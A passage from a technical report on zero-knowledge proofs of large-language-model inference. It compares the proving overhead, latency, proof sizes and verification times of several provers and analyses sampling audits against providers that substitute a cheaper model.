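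Many of the designs also target the wrong operations. Nine of the twenty mainly speed up multi-scalar multiplication or the number-theoretic transform, but provers for large language models rely heavily on sumchecks and lookups. None was built specifically for lookups or designed to reuse commitments to fixed weights, and only one speeds up building the witness.

A specialized chip could also be out of date by the time it is ready. In a few years, designers of proof systems have moved from 256-bit numbers to 31-bit ones and from elliptic curves to hashes. A chip built for large numbers would have lost much of its value. Xia and colleagues therefore favor programmable designs and the AI chips that providers already own. One project ran proof operations on Google's TPUs. Compared with an earlier GPU program, it was up to ten times faster at the number-theoretic transform and about as fast at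 multi-scalar multiplication.

### What theory allows

Nobody has shown that proving a computation must take much more work than running it. *Proving as Fast as Computing* (Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, 2021) shows that the overhead can stay below a fixed constant for computations written as Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that work on single bits. If the circuit has *N* gates, the prover needs at most *cN* gates, where *c* doesn't depend on *N*.

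Earlier methods achieved this only for arithmetic over large finite fields. For general Boolean circuits, their overhead grew slowly with the size of the computation. If it grew in proportion to the base-2 logarithm of *N*, for example, making the computation a million times larger would add about 20 to that logarithm. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum removed this growth. Standard techniques can also make their proofs zero-knowledge.

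The result has several limitations for anyone who wants to prove AI inference today. The theorem doesn't guarantee that *c* is small. It also allows a cheating prover a fixed chance of success, which the designer can choose. Reducing that chance from one half to about one in a trillion would take 40 repetitions, and 40 times the work. The protocol also needs hash functions that take unusually little computation. Checking takes about as long as the computation itself unless the verifier does secret preparatory work of about the same size.

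Whether overhead is constant also depends on how one measures work. In comments on Ron-Zewi and Rothblum's paper, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich points out that the usual ways for one program to simulate another already add more than a constant factor. Gate counts can also hide a large difference in running time. A tensor core multiplies two 8-bit numbers with a few hundred gates built into the chip, which finish almost instantly. A prover that treated each of those gates as data would have to process them with ordinary instructions.

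Flock, a prover released in 2026, shows what overhead is possible in practice for a simpler task, proving large batches of hash computations. Its design builds on the theory of constant overhead. Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026) report in *Flock* that it proves about 42,000 SHA-256 steps per second on one core of an Apple M4 Max processor, with an overhead of less than 250 times. Rothblum's blog post about the system gives the overhead as about 170 times for SHA-256 and 245 times for Keccak, another standard hash function.

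The overhead depends on the baseline here, as it does for AI. The comparison runs the ordinary hashes one at a time and without the processor's special hashing instructions. Rothblum leaves these instructions out because they would not help with other Boolean computations, but a user who only wants hashes would use them. If the instructions made ordinary hashing five times faster, the overhead for SHA-256 would rise from 170 times to 850 times.

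Flock is fast for two main reasons. Hash functions work on bits, and Flock uses a finite field suited to bits instead of representing each bit as a number modulo a large prime. It also proves many copies of the same circuit together. Systems that can prove any program lack this second advantage, and Rothblum puts their overhead at ten thousand to a million times.

Language models also repeat the same operations in every layer, and provers designed for them benefit similarly. FlashProve's overhead of 72 and Sable's of about 50 to 90 are lower than Flock's, even though optimized GPU inference is a demanding baseline. This is probably because most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which takes unusually little computation to prove. A hash function has no such shortcut, so the prover has to handle every nonlinear bit operation.

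A constant overhead still causes a delay if the constant is greater than one. Suppose a GPU needs 0.5 seconds to process a batch of text and proving it takes three times as much work. On the same GPU, at the same efficiency, the proof takes 1.5 seconds. A batch ten times larger takes 5 seconds to process and 15 to prove, so the wait grows with the amount of text even though the theorem keeps the ratio from growing.

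The overhead could in principle fall below one if the rest of a model took as little work to prove as the matrix products in Thaler's test. Even then, running and proving the model would take more work than just running it.

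## Why high proving throughput still leaves a long wait

A prover can prove tokens as fast as a service produces them while each user still waits minutes for a proof. For instance, ten provers that each take two minutes per proof can together finish a proof every 12 seconds.

Developers often publish only the throughput. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, notes that the start-up Attestable reported speeds of 53 tokens per second for one sequence of about 16,000 tokens and 77 for four sequences of about 4,000, but no proving times. If each test produced a single proof, dividing the tokens by the speed gives waits of about five minutes and three and a half minutes.

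### The wait behind FlashProve's throughput

FlashProve reaches its usual speed by proving 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, so the batch takes

$$\frac{24 \times 1{,}024 \text{ tokens}}{111.23 \text{ tokens per second}} \approx 221 \text{ seconds}.$$

Razzaq reports 221 to 226 seconds per batch, and *Sable* gives 223. This agreement is weak evidence, since the developers probably calculated the speed by dividing the number of tokens by the time.

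All 24 proofs probably finish together, so a user would wait the full 221 seconds. According to Pogorelec, the weights pass through the GPU in layer-sized pieces. Loading each layer 24 times would be wasteful, so the prover presumably takes every window through a layer before loading the next.

A request may also have to wait for a batch to start. Suppose one request arrives every 9.2 seconds, the fastest rate one GPU can handle, and each batch starts when the previous one ends. The average request then waits 110 seconds for its batch to start and 221 seconds for the proof, or about five and a half minutes in all. A request that just misses a batch waits more than seven minutes.

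Batching can also create a privacy problem. *Sable* warns that its proofs, which are not zero-knowledge, reveal every prompt in a batch to any verifier. With such proofs, a provider could safely batch only requests from the same client, who might not send enough to fill a batch. Song requires that batching not expose other users' requests and that a proof's arrival time not depend on anything secret.

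### When proving is faster than writing

Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or one every 22.6 milliseconds on average. Its serving engine generates one token every 37.4 milliseconds for a single user. The prover is faster per token because it starts from the finished text and can process all the positions together, while the engine must generate tokens one at a time.

For a prompt of 96 tokens and a reply of 4,000, the engine takes about 150 seconds to write the reply, and the prover then takes 92.5 seconds to prove it, so the user gets the proof after about 242 seconds. If the same user immediately asks for another reply of this length, a second GPU can prove the first reply while the engine writes the next one, and it will be idle for almost a minute before the next reply is ready. The prover therefore keeps up with this user, but each proof still arrives a minute and a half after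 the reply is finished.

The break-even point is a reply of about 2,470 tokens, which takes as long to write as the prover needs for the whole sequence.

### Why proving still takes many more GPUs

An inference engine serving one user wastes most of the GPU's capacity because it has to read all the weights from memory to produce a single token. When it serves 32 users together, it can read each weight once and use it for 32 tokens. This lets Sable's engine generate about 16 times as many tokens per second. The prover already processes thousands of positions together, so it gains much less from adding sequences. Going from one sequence to four makes it only 1.46 times as fast per token.

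In MoonMath.ai's serving test, one GPU running the integer model took about 77 seconds to serve 32 users, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. Proving all 147,456 tokens at Sable's best speed for this model would take one GPU about 38 minutes, so a provider would need about 30 GPUs for the proofs to keep up. SGLang did the same job with the 8-bit floating-point model in 45 seconds, and matching that would take about 50 GPUs.

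### Why a proof of one token is slow

If 4,096 tokens take 92.5 seconds, it might seem that one token should take 22.6 milliseconds. In fact it would take far longer.

One reason is that each token depends on everything before it. To compute the scores for the 4,000th token, the model uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in every layer. An error in any of these could make the result wrong, so a proof of the last token has to cover them or rely on earlier proofs that did. A provider that made a fresh proof of the whole text after each of 4,000 tokens would have to prove 1 + 2 + … + 4,000 positions, or about 8 million, compared with 4,000 for a single proof of the finished text.

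*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) explains that a proof of the generation process itself would have the same problem. It would need either a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length or a model of the computer's memory that requires a lot of computation.

Linking each token's proof to earlier ones would avoid the repetition, but much of the work would still be the same for one token as for thousands. The published times allow a rough estimate of this fixed part. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for one sequence and 253.1 for four. If every sequence adds the same amount of time, each adds about 54 seconds, and the fixed part takes 39. The same calculation for FlashProve gives about 7 seconds per window and a fixed part of 52 seconds. It predicts 503 seconds for a batch of 64 windows, close to the actual time of about 530.

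*Sable* attributes the savings from larger batches to better use of the GPU and to shared work on the weights, lookup tables and final opening. If the fixed 39 seconds also applied to a single-token proof, 4,000 such proofs would take one GPU about 43 hours, compared with a minute and a half for the whole reply.

### Why the rounds have to run in order

A GPU does thousands of calculations in parallel, but a proof also contains a long series of steps that must run in order. Each random challenge has to come after the message it tests.

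In the earlier matrix example, the cheating prover needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, and the verifier expected 144 at the random challenge *x* = 4. If the prover had known that the challenge would be 4, it could have sent

$$g(x) = 40 + 26x.$$

The values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 66, which add up to 106, and the value at 4 is 144. The verifier would have accepted a false matrix product.

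With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the prover doesn't have to wait for the verifier to send challenges, but it must still finish each message and hash it to get the next challenge. Sable runs about 3,800 small sumcheck rounds per layer, and each takes 12 to 18 microseconds regardless of its size. Over 64 layers, the rounds take about 3 to 4 seconds. In the 37.4 milliseconds that the engine takes to generate a token, the prover could complete at most about 3,100 rounds, fewer than one layer requires.

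A shorter input doesn't help much, because halving the number of terms removes only one round from a sumcheck. Faster hashing helps more, because every round includes a hashing step. MoonMath.ai cut that step from 25.9 to 8.8 microseconds by spreading it across several GPU threads. It also plans to merge many small sumchecks into fewer large ones, so that the small ones share rounds.

Starting the commit pass while the model is still generating its output would save at most about 15 of Sable's 92.5 seconds, because the pass takes only about a sixth of that time.

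### Proving a long reply in segments

A provider could divide a reply into segments, like the 100-token blocks considered earlier, and prove each one while the model writes the next. The user would then wait only for the proof of the last segment. Each proof would have to show that it used the same keys and values as the earlier proofs, for example by opening shared commitments.

The table shows estimates of how this would affect the 4,000-token reply. They assume 39 seconds of fixed time per proof, with the remaining 54 seconds divided among the segments. Sable doesn't offer this option, and the estimates leave out the work of linking the segments.

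| Segments | GPUs needed to keep up | Total GPU time | Wait after the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93 seconds | 93 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 131 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 209 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 8 | 3 | 365 seconds | 46 seconds |

Using two segments seems worthwhile because it cuts the wait by almost 30% and still needs only one GPU. One is enough because the model takes longer to write half the reply (75 seconds) than the prover takes to prove it (66 seconds). Each additional segment shortens the wait by less, since the wait can't fall below the fixed 39 seconds.

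Splitting the reply into four segments would not shorten the wait with only one GPU. Each segment would take 37 seconds to write and 52 seconds to prove, so segments would queue for proving, and the last proof would arrive slightly later than a single proof of the whole reply.

Segments also give the client some evidence early. With two segments, the first proof arrives about nine seconds before the reply ends, and a client who discovers a substituted model can stop reading then. Segments would also help with texts too long for a single proof.

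### What more machines can do

More machines shorten the wait only if they can share the work of a single proof.

Gailly and colleagues report that spreading the work over several machines raises DeepProve's throughput to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. On a single server, DeepProve proves 174 GPT-2 tokens per minute, so a 500-token reply takes almost three minutes. The proof would take 16 seconds if the higher rate applied to one GPT-2 reply, but each user would still wait almost three minutes if that rate came from proving many replies in parallel. They say that distribution also improves proving time, so at least part of the gain seems to come from splitting a single proof across machines. But these models have at most 270 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen2.5-32B.

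One natural way to split the proof of a large model across GPUs is by layer. Once inference has finished, the input to every layer is known, so different GPUs could prove different layers in parallel. The prover would commit to the values that pass from one group of layers to the next so that the separate proofs can be linked.

During development, MoonMath.ai often timed proofs of only 8 of the model's 64 layers. These took about 16 seconds for 4,096 tokens, compared with 108 seconds for a full proof, and 61 seconds for 16,384 tokens, compared with 479. If linking the parts took no time, eight GPUs proving eight layers each might therefore be 6.7 times as fast as one GPU on the shorter text and 7.9 times as fast on the longer one.

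With one layer on each of 64 GPUs, the same calculation gives about 5 seconds for the shorter text. The total GPU time would almost triple, because every GPU would repeat about 3 seconds of work that doesn't depend on the number of layers. Dividing a single layer among several GPUs would be harder still, because the GPUs would have to combine their partial sums in each round before receiving the next challenge.

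Provers for the blockchain Ethereum already work at this scale. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and its developers want the network's computers to be able to check a proof instead of rerunning all the transactions. In 2025 the Ethereum Foundation set a target of proving 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, which leaves some time to send the proof. That October, the company Brevis announced that its prover had finished 99.6% of blocks in under 12 seconds on 64 RTX 5090 gaming GPUs, averaging 6.9 seconds. Such provers run the block, then split the record of that run into pieces, prove the pieces in parallel and use recursion to combine the proofs.

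At the average speed, proving each block takes about 440 seconds of GPU time, nearly five times as much as a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens. The two systems use GPUs with the same type of chip, so a proof in 5 to 10 seconds seems a realistic goal for a language model of this size if a provider can use dozens of GPUs for a single reply. A ten-second proof would arrive in time for a pending bank payment, but it would still take more than 250 times as long as generating one token.

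### Backlogs and fleet size

If tokens arrive at a rate of *λ* per second and the provers handle *μ* per second, the backlog *B* after *t* seconds is

$$B(t) = B(0) + (\lambda - \mu)\,t,$$

as long as there is a backlog. Suppose one FlashProve GPU handles 111 tokens per second and receives 150. After an hour, 140,400 tokens are waiting, and a new request has to wait 21 minutes before the prover gets to it. If arrivals then drop to 60 tokens per second, the backlog takes another 46 minutes to clear.

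Queues form even when the prover is fast enough on average, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and every proof takes the same time *T*, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a proof starts:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)}\,T,$$

where *ρ* is the fraction of time the prover is busy. This fits Sable well, since its proving times hardly vary for texts of the same length. With *T* = 92.5 seconds, the average wait is 46 seconds if the prover is busy half the time, about three minutes at 80% and almost 15 minutes at 95%. A provider can reduce these waits by letting many GPUs share one queue, so that each request goes to whichever GPU is free first, but it still needs some spare capacity.

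For a large service, the number of GPUs becomes enormous. Suppose a provider processes 1 million tokens per second, counting prompts and replies, and wants to prove all of them with FlashProve at 110 tokens per second per GPU. It needs

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{110} \approx 9{,}100$$

The provider would need about 9,100 H100s for proving alone. FlashProve's overhead of 72 implies that about 126 GPUs could process the same number of prompt tokens without proofs. Each prover also needs 24 CPU cores and 290 GB of main memory, so the fleet would need about 218,000 cores and 2.6 million GB. Keeping the provers busy only 80% of the time would take about 11,400 GPUs.

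Some clients would accept this wait. Razzaq suggests that a regulator could use FlashProve to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. The regulator would need the provers to keep up with inference but could easily wait four minutes for a proof. For a user who wants the proof sooner, the provider could prove each window separately instead of in batches. This would cut the wait from 221 seconds to 59, but each GPU would handle only 17.41 tokens per second, and the fleet would grow to about 57,000 GPUs.

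## The time needed to send and verify a proof

Even if a prover finished a FlashProve proof when the model finished its reply, a client with a 100-megabit connection would still need 1.5 seconds to download the proof and at least 17 seconds to check it. That delay is too long for live chat, conversation or robot control.

### What the verifier does

Sable's verifier first checks that every token belongs to the vocabulary, that the reply ended where the stopping rule requires, and that any random choices came from the agreed seed. It then compares the weight commitment in the proof with the published one. *Sable* explains that these quick checks come first so that a proof for the wrong weights fails before any slow computation. A client can therefore reject such a proof quickly but has to complete every check before accepting a proof.

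Next, the verifier recomputes the random challenges by hashing the prover's messages in order. It repeats the test from the matrix example for each sumcheck round. A proof of 4,096 tokens involves about 506,000 challenges and 11 million multiplications in the extended field.

The verifier must also check that the claims match the committed data, which are far too large to read in full. It picks 153 random positions in the encoded data, and the prover reveals the value at each one, along with a hash path, which is the set of hashes needed to check that value against the commitment. To make the commitment, the prover hashed the data in pieces, then hashed the results in pairs, and repeated this until one hash remained at the top of a tree. With eight pieces, the tree has three levels above them, so the verifier can check a piece by hashing it and combining the result with three other hashes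 from the prover. If the final result matches the committed value at the top, the piece is genuine. With a million pieces, the prover needs to supply only 20 hashes to check each one.

Provers that use elliptic curves can replace the hash paths with an equation. Suppose a prover hides the numbers 3, 4 and 12 as the curve points 3*G*, 4*G* and 12*G*, where *G* is a public point. With large secret numbers, nobody can work back from the points to the numbers. A pairing is a function *e* of two points whose result depends only on the product of the hidden numbers, so the verifier can check that

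$$e(3G, 4G) = e(12G, G).$$

If the prover had used 13 instead of 12, the two sides would differ.

### Proof sizes and verification times

The table gives the published figures and the time to send each proof at 100 megabits per second. One MiB is about 5% larger than one MB.

| System | What the proof covers | Proof size | Sending time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, about 16,000 tokens | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.4–0.7 s | 0.157–0.648 s |
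| DeepProve | GPT-2 or Gemma 3 | – | – | 1–3.7 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | 1.5 s | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 11 s | 18.8 s on one core |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 345.7 MiB | 29 s | 40.2 s on one core |
| Sable | All three models, 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | 106–477 MiB | 9–40 s | 19–56 s on one core |

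Attestable's proofs are the only ones in the table that a client could download and check in about a second. But noze notes that Attestable has not published its proof system, the number of positions the verifier checks, or a security analysis. Checking fewer positions makes a proof smaller and faster to verify but easier to forge, so outsiders can't tell how much of the advantage comes from a better design.

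FlashProve's verifier takes 21 seconds to check a proof on one thread and 17 seconds on 24, which by Amdahl's law suggests that only about a fifth of the work runs in parallel. An auditor with many proofs would do better to check 24 at once, each on its own thread. If the threads didn't slow each other down, the auditor would finish a proof every 0.9 seconds on average instead of every 17. FlashProve also has a second verifier, written in Lean. Pogorelec reports that it is slow but serves as a reference, and that it agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

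Much of Sable's verification time comes from unfinished software. Verifying 4,096 tokens takes 18.8 seconds, of which the compiled part of the program takes 1.3. Most of the rest goes to Python code that handles 1.4 million separate messages. MoonMath.ai estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds. That would still miss the half-second target for the first token of a chat reply.

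Checking a Sable proof on one CPU core takes about ten times as long as running the model on a GPU, which took 1.86 seconds. A client with a suitable GPU and the public weights could rerun the model instead, so the proof helps clients who have neither. If we roughly assume that one CPU core does 100 billion operations per second, it would need about 45 minutes to run the model on 4,096 tokens. The work of verification also grows slowly with the length of the text. When the text grows from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the prover has to commit to 5.4 times as many values, but the verifier does only 2.2 times as much hashing and 1.5 times as many multiplications.

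Some proofs that can be verified in milliseconds cover only part of a model's computation. Song reports verifying an 8 MiB proof in 10.1 milliseconds, but that proof covers a random sample of the computation. Sampled proofs can also be slow to verify. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the verifier took 46.3 seconds to check one for a model with 70 billion parameters.

A complete proof from a general-purpose prover, which can prove that any program ran correctly, can take only milliseconds to verify. Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* compares six such provers on programs of eight sizes. RISC Zero's proofs took 10 to 24 milliseconds to verify, with no upward trend as the program became 128 times larger. Most of the other verification times were between about 10 and 140 milliseconds. For the smallest program, the proofs ranged from 126 KB to 1.7 MB, and RISC Zero's 223 KB proof would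 take about 18 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second. StarkWare, the company behind Starknet, makes two of the six provers, but RISC Zero is a competitor's product.

Groth16, a 2016 system based on elliptic curves, produces the smallest widely used proofs. Each proof has three curve points, about 200 bytes in all, and takes a few milliseconds to check.

### Sending a proof with every reply

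A faster connection shortens the time needed to download a proof but not the time needed to verify it. At one gigabit per second, a FlashProve proof downloads in 0.15 seconds and Sable's 134.8 MiB proof in 1.1 seconds. On a phone with a 20-megabit-per-second connection, the same downloads take 7.5 and 57 seconds.

At about four bytes per token, 1,024 tokens of text take up 4 KB, so a FlashProve proof is more than 4,000 times as large as the text it covers.

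Proving each token separately would be far worse. A service that generates 50 tokens per second and attaches a FlashProve proof to each would send one user about 7.5 gigabits per second. The user would need about 1,050 processor threads to verify the proofs as fast as they arrive, and each token would still appear more than 21 seconds late.

### Why fast provers make large proofs

Hash-based proofs are large because the prover has to reveal real data at every position the verifier picks. Sable arranges its committed values in about 32,600 columns. At each of the 153 positions, it reveals four numbers from every column, and each number takes four bytes:

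$$32{,}600 \times 4 \times 153 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 80 \text{ million bytes}.$$

That is about 76 MiB, more than half of the 134.8 MiB proof. Hash paths and sumcheck messages make up most of the rest.

The verifier needs to check 153 positions to catch a cheating prover. Under the bound *Sable* uses, a false claim has about a 72% chance of passing the check at each position, and about one chance in 10²² of passing all of them. The prover must also solve a puzzle that takes about a billion attempts before it learns the positions, so it takes a lot of computation to keep trying until it gets positions that let a false claim pass.

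Adding more redundancy would reduce the number of positions. By the same bound, extending the data to 16 times its original length, instead of twice, would cut the number of positions to about a quarter, but the prover would have to hash eight times as many numbers.

A better layout can shrink a proof with less extra computation. MoonMath.ai reduced the number of columns from 84,800 to 32,600, let data of different sizes share hash paths, and made several other changes, which together cut the 4,096-token proof from 360 to about 134 MiB. Proving time initially rose from 101 to 108 seconds, though stricter security checks introduced at the same time may account for part of the increase.

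Elliptic-curve proofs are small, but the prover has to work with much larger numbers. Groth16 also requires a separate trusted setup for each circuit, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs. A large quantum computer could also break elliptic-curve proofs. Razzaq reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve's hash-based proofs as secure against quantum computers. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, suggests that hash-based proofs suit applications with few verifiers or looser limits on proof size. By that standard, they suit audits of AI systems better than a chat service with millions of users.

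### Making the proof smaller with recursion

Recursion can combine a fast prover with a small proof. The provider first makes a large proof of the inference. It then runs the verifier on that proof and makes a second proof that the verifier accepted it. The client receives only the second proof, which can be much smaller because checking a proof takes far less computation than running the model.

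Verification time depends mostly on how much hashing the verifier does. For 4,096 tokens, Sable's verifier originally performed 17.8 million steps of the hash function BLAKE3, each handling up to 64 bytes. The smaller layout and other changes reduced the number of steps to 4.2 million.

BLAKE3 works on 32-bit words, which don't fit in Sable's 31-bit field, so the prover splits each word into four bytes. Whenever the hash function combines two bytes, the prover looks up the result in a table of all 65,536 possible pairs. One hash step requires 5,344 committed values.

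MoonMath.ai has built this part and measured 1.3 microseconds per hash step in large batches. At that rate, hashing adds about 5.5 seconds (6%) to a 4,096-token proof and about 12 seconds (3%) to a 16,384-token proof. The verifier's other arithmetic would add more. *Sable* estimates that the complete first recursive layer takes about 10% of the main proof's time, which would be roughly 9 seconds for 4,096 tokens. This estimate comes from the timing model that predicted less than half of the main proof's actual time.

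One layer would probably not make the proof small enough. MoonMath.ai plans several, with extra redundancy in the last one, and has left enough security margin for up to four. It has not yet built the circuits for the remaining arithmetic, the program that records the verifier's run, or the outer layers, which would also make the proof zero-knowledge.

Recursion adds proving time but can still shorten the client's total wait. As an invented example, suppose all the layers add 15 seconds and produce a 1 MB proof that takes 0.1 seconds to check. With today's verifier and a 100-megabit connection, the client would finish checking the recursive proof after about 108 seconds, compared with 123 for the original. With a gigabit connection and a compiled verifier that takes three seconds, the client would finish checking the original proof sooner, after 97 seconds.

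A provider could cut the computation needed for recursion several-fold by using a hash function designed for proofs, but the proof's security would then depend on a less established function. Faster proofs of standard hashes, like Flock's, would avoid this tradeoff, and Rothblum writes that typical applications spend the vast majority of their proving time on hashes. Another option is to wrap a hash-based proof in a smaller proof of a different kind. *Zero-knowledge proofs for Aptos Keyless*, a plan for a blockchain login system, considers this approach and suggests a target size of about 1.5 KiB. But if the outer proof uses elliptic curves, the client loses the hash-based proof's protection against quantum computers.

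### Why checks take longer than a microsecond

Automated trading would need a proof to be checked within microseconds, but Attestable's fastest published check takes 157,000 microseconds. Just reading Attestable's smallest proof in one microsecond would require about 4.6 terabytes per second, more than an H100's memory bandwidth.

The number of hash steps is an even bigger obstacle for Sable. *Sable* puts one step at a few hundred nanoseconds on a CPU core, and the verifier must compute 4.2 million of them. About 1.7 million of those form a chain in which each step needs the previous result. At 300 nanoseconds per step, the chain alone takes about half a second, however many cores the verifier has.

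Checking even an ordinary digital signature takes more than a microsecond. A signature shows only that the holder of a secret key approved a message, which is much simpler than proving a computation. In 2011, the designers of Ed25519, now a common signature scheme, measured 273,364 processor cycles for one check, or about 114 microseconds at 2.4 GHz. Newer processors still need tens of microseconds.

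Moving the verifier closer can noticeably speed up a signature check, which takes 114 microseconds, the time a signal needs to cover about 23 kilometers of optical fiber. Attestable's verification takes 157 milliseconds, in which the signal could travel about 31,000 kilometers, or three-quarters of the way around the Earth, so moving that verifier closer would save almost no time.

No known theorem makes these practical limits permanent. For example, a prover could send the intermediate results of Sable's hash chain so that many cores could check different parts at once. This would make the proof larger but remove the half-second minimum.

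In theory, verification time can be almost independent of the amount of computation. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) constructs interactive proofs for a broad class of computations that use a limited amount of memory. For an input of length *n*, the computation can take up to *n* raised to a multiple of log *n* steps, but the verifier's time grows only as a fixed power of *n*. With an input of length 1,000, the computation could take around 10³⁰ steps, while a verifier whose time grew as *n*² would need about a million. The theorem leaves the fixed power unspecified, so it doesn't guarantee a check in microseconds. The verifier also has to read the request and the reply, which takes longer for longer texts unless it has processed some of the text in advance.

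## Proving a sample of the work, or proving it later

A provider that sends its replies before proving them can take minutes or hours to make a proof. It can also prove only a few of the replies, a few layers of the model, or a small model that screens the replies. These partial proofs save computation, but each weakens the guarantee in a different way.

### Committing before anyone chooses what to check

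A provider that proves its work later might change its account of it after learning what the auditor will check. Commitments prevent this, and what they must cover depends on how much the provider will prove.

To prove the whole computation, the provider has to fix the weights, the prompt, the reply, and any other inputs, such as hidden instructions and the random seed. In an integer model, these inputs determine every intermediate value, so an honest provider can recompute those values for the proof instead of storing them. For the same reason, a false reply has no valid proof, so extra time doesn't help a dishonest provider find one.

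For a partial proof, the provider also has to commit to the values between all the layers before it knows which layer the auditor will pick. Otherwise, if the auditor asked for a proof of layer 20 alone, a provider that had used a cheaper model could invent an input for layer 20, run that one layer of the real model, and prove the result. A provider could still commit to invented values, but then at least one layer's output would not follow from its input, and the auditor might pick that layer.

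A floating-point service has to record some values as it runs, because a second run may give different ones. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit system in which the server records the scores used to choose each token and sends the client a commitment to them with the reply. The records take about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models, and making them lowered throughput by 1% or less. A service that writes a million tokens per second would accumulate about 86 terabytes a day, so the server may delete the records once the deadline for requesting an audit has passed. Song's system records much more, and with Qwen3-4B, throughput fell by about 1% for one user with a short text and by 13% for eight users with texts of 8,192 tokens.

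The auditor should choose what to check only after the commitments are final. In *zkLLMPoT*, for example, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to those texts.

The provider must not be able to influence the choice either. With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, it can keep altering a false commitment until the hash picks only correct parts, which takes few attempts when the sample is small. *Seal, Then Sample* reports a test of this attack on GPT-2 in which two of 25 parts were false and the proof covered ten. A random choice of ten misses both false parts about 35% of the time, and the attacker needed three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

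To stop this attack, the random choice has to come from the auditor or a public source of random numbers, after someone other than the provider has recorded the commitments. That record should allow only one set of commitments per request. Otherwise the provider could register several and later use whichever set would pass. A provider that dislikes the choice could also claim that its prover crashed, so the auditor has to set a deadline and treat a missing proof as a failure.

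*Seal, Then Sample* also describes a simulation of a service that proves its replies after sending them, using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Twelve short requests arrived in three groups. The server returned each group's replies and then took 109 to 140 seconds to make a partial proof for the group. In the last group, the experimenters changed one token of a reply after making the proof, and the verifier rejected it, but a real client would already have read the altered reply.

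### Proving randomly chosen replies

Suppose a fraction *f* of a service's replies are false, meaning that the committed model did not produce them. If an auditor picks *n* replies at random and demands a full proof of each, the chance of picking at least one false reply is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of replies are false, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one false reply is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of proofs needed grows quickly as cheating becomes rarer.

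| Share of replies that are false | Proofs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the service. One GPU running FlashProve in full batches could prove 300 windows in under 50 minutes, whether the auditor picked them from a hundred thousand replies or a billion.

The added cost is the overhead multiplied by the share of replies the provider proves. With an overhead of 72 times, proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 7% to GPU cost. A service with 300,000 replies a day would make 300 proofs daily, and a larger service could prove a smaller share. Song's prover takes about 103 times as long as generating a reply for one user, so proving 1% of replies would roughly double the computation. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1%.

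Random audits are good at finding frequent cheating, but they give little protection against a single bad reply. If the auditor picks one reply in 1,000, a particular false reply has a 99.9% chance of going unproved. Even a provider that falsified 100 replies to one customer would escape detection about 90% of the time. A harmful reply that the committed model did write would pass the audit even if the auditor picked it.

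The auditor also has to keep the provider from recognizing its requests. If the provider could identify them by the auditor's account or style of question, it could answer them honestly and cheat on the rest. Guo and colleagues have the auditor pose as an ordinary user and reveal itself only after the reply arrives. The auditor could instead pick from all users' requests, which avoids this problem but lets the auditor see private prompts unless the proof hides them.

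The formula assumes that a false reply always fails its check, which isn't true if the check allows for floating-point differences. In *IMMACULATE*, the server has to show how far its committed scores are from those of a full-precision version of the model. For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded a chosen limit at 0.017% of tokens when the server honestly ran the 16-bit model. The share rose to 1.7% when it used an 8-bit version and 11% when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

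To avoid accusing honest servers, Guo and colleagues set a strict threshold for calling a reply false. Across four models and three sets of questions, one audit then caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies from 8-bit versions. For the two models they tested with a smaller substitute, it caught 42% to 99%. If an audit catches a false reply with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one becomes

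$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

If 10% of replies are false and an audit of a false reply has a 1% chance of detecting it, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about 3,000 audits, compared with 29 if audits detected every false reply they checked. Even 3,000 audits is very few for a service with millions of users.

The prototype ran these audits on a CPU with trusted hardware instead of making zero-knowledge proofs, and an audit took 400 to 900 times as long as GPU inference. The experiments are good evidence for the statistics, but they don't show how long the proofs would take.

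### Proving some of the layers

A provider can also prove a few layers of every reply, rather than proving a few replies in full. Wang's NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the values passed between layers. Its tests ran on one CPU and used small layers.

| Part of the model | Width | Proving time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full layer | 64 | 39.5 s | Measured |
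| One full layer | 128 | 94.2 s | Measured |
| Attention in one layer | 256 | 184.3 s | Measured |
| Fully connected part of one layer | 768 | 6.3 s | Measured |
| One full layer of GPT-2 | 768 | About 68 s | Projected for a GPU |
| All 12 layers of GPT-2 | 768 | About 14 minutes, or 2 minutes on 12 GPUs | Projected |

Wang never measured a full layer of GPT-2, because even a full layer of width 256 needed more than the test machine's 64 GB of memory. Wang reported in an earlier abstract that NanoZK proves "GPT-2 scale transformers" in 43 seconds, but according to the revised paper, that time covers setup and proving for only the fully connected part of a single layer. The abstract's verification time of 23 milliseconds is also close to the time for checking that part alone. Wang now projects that proving all of GPT-2 would take about six minutes on one thread.

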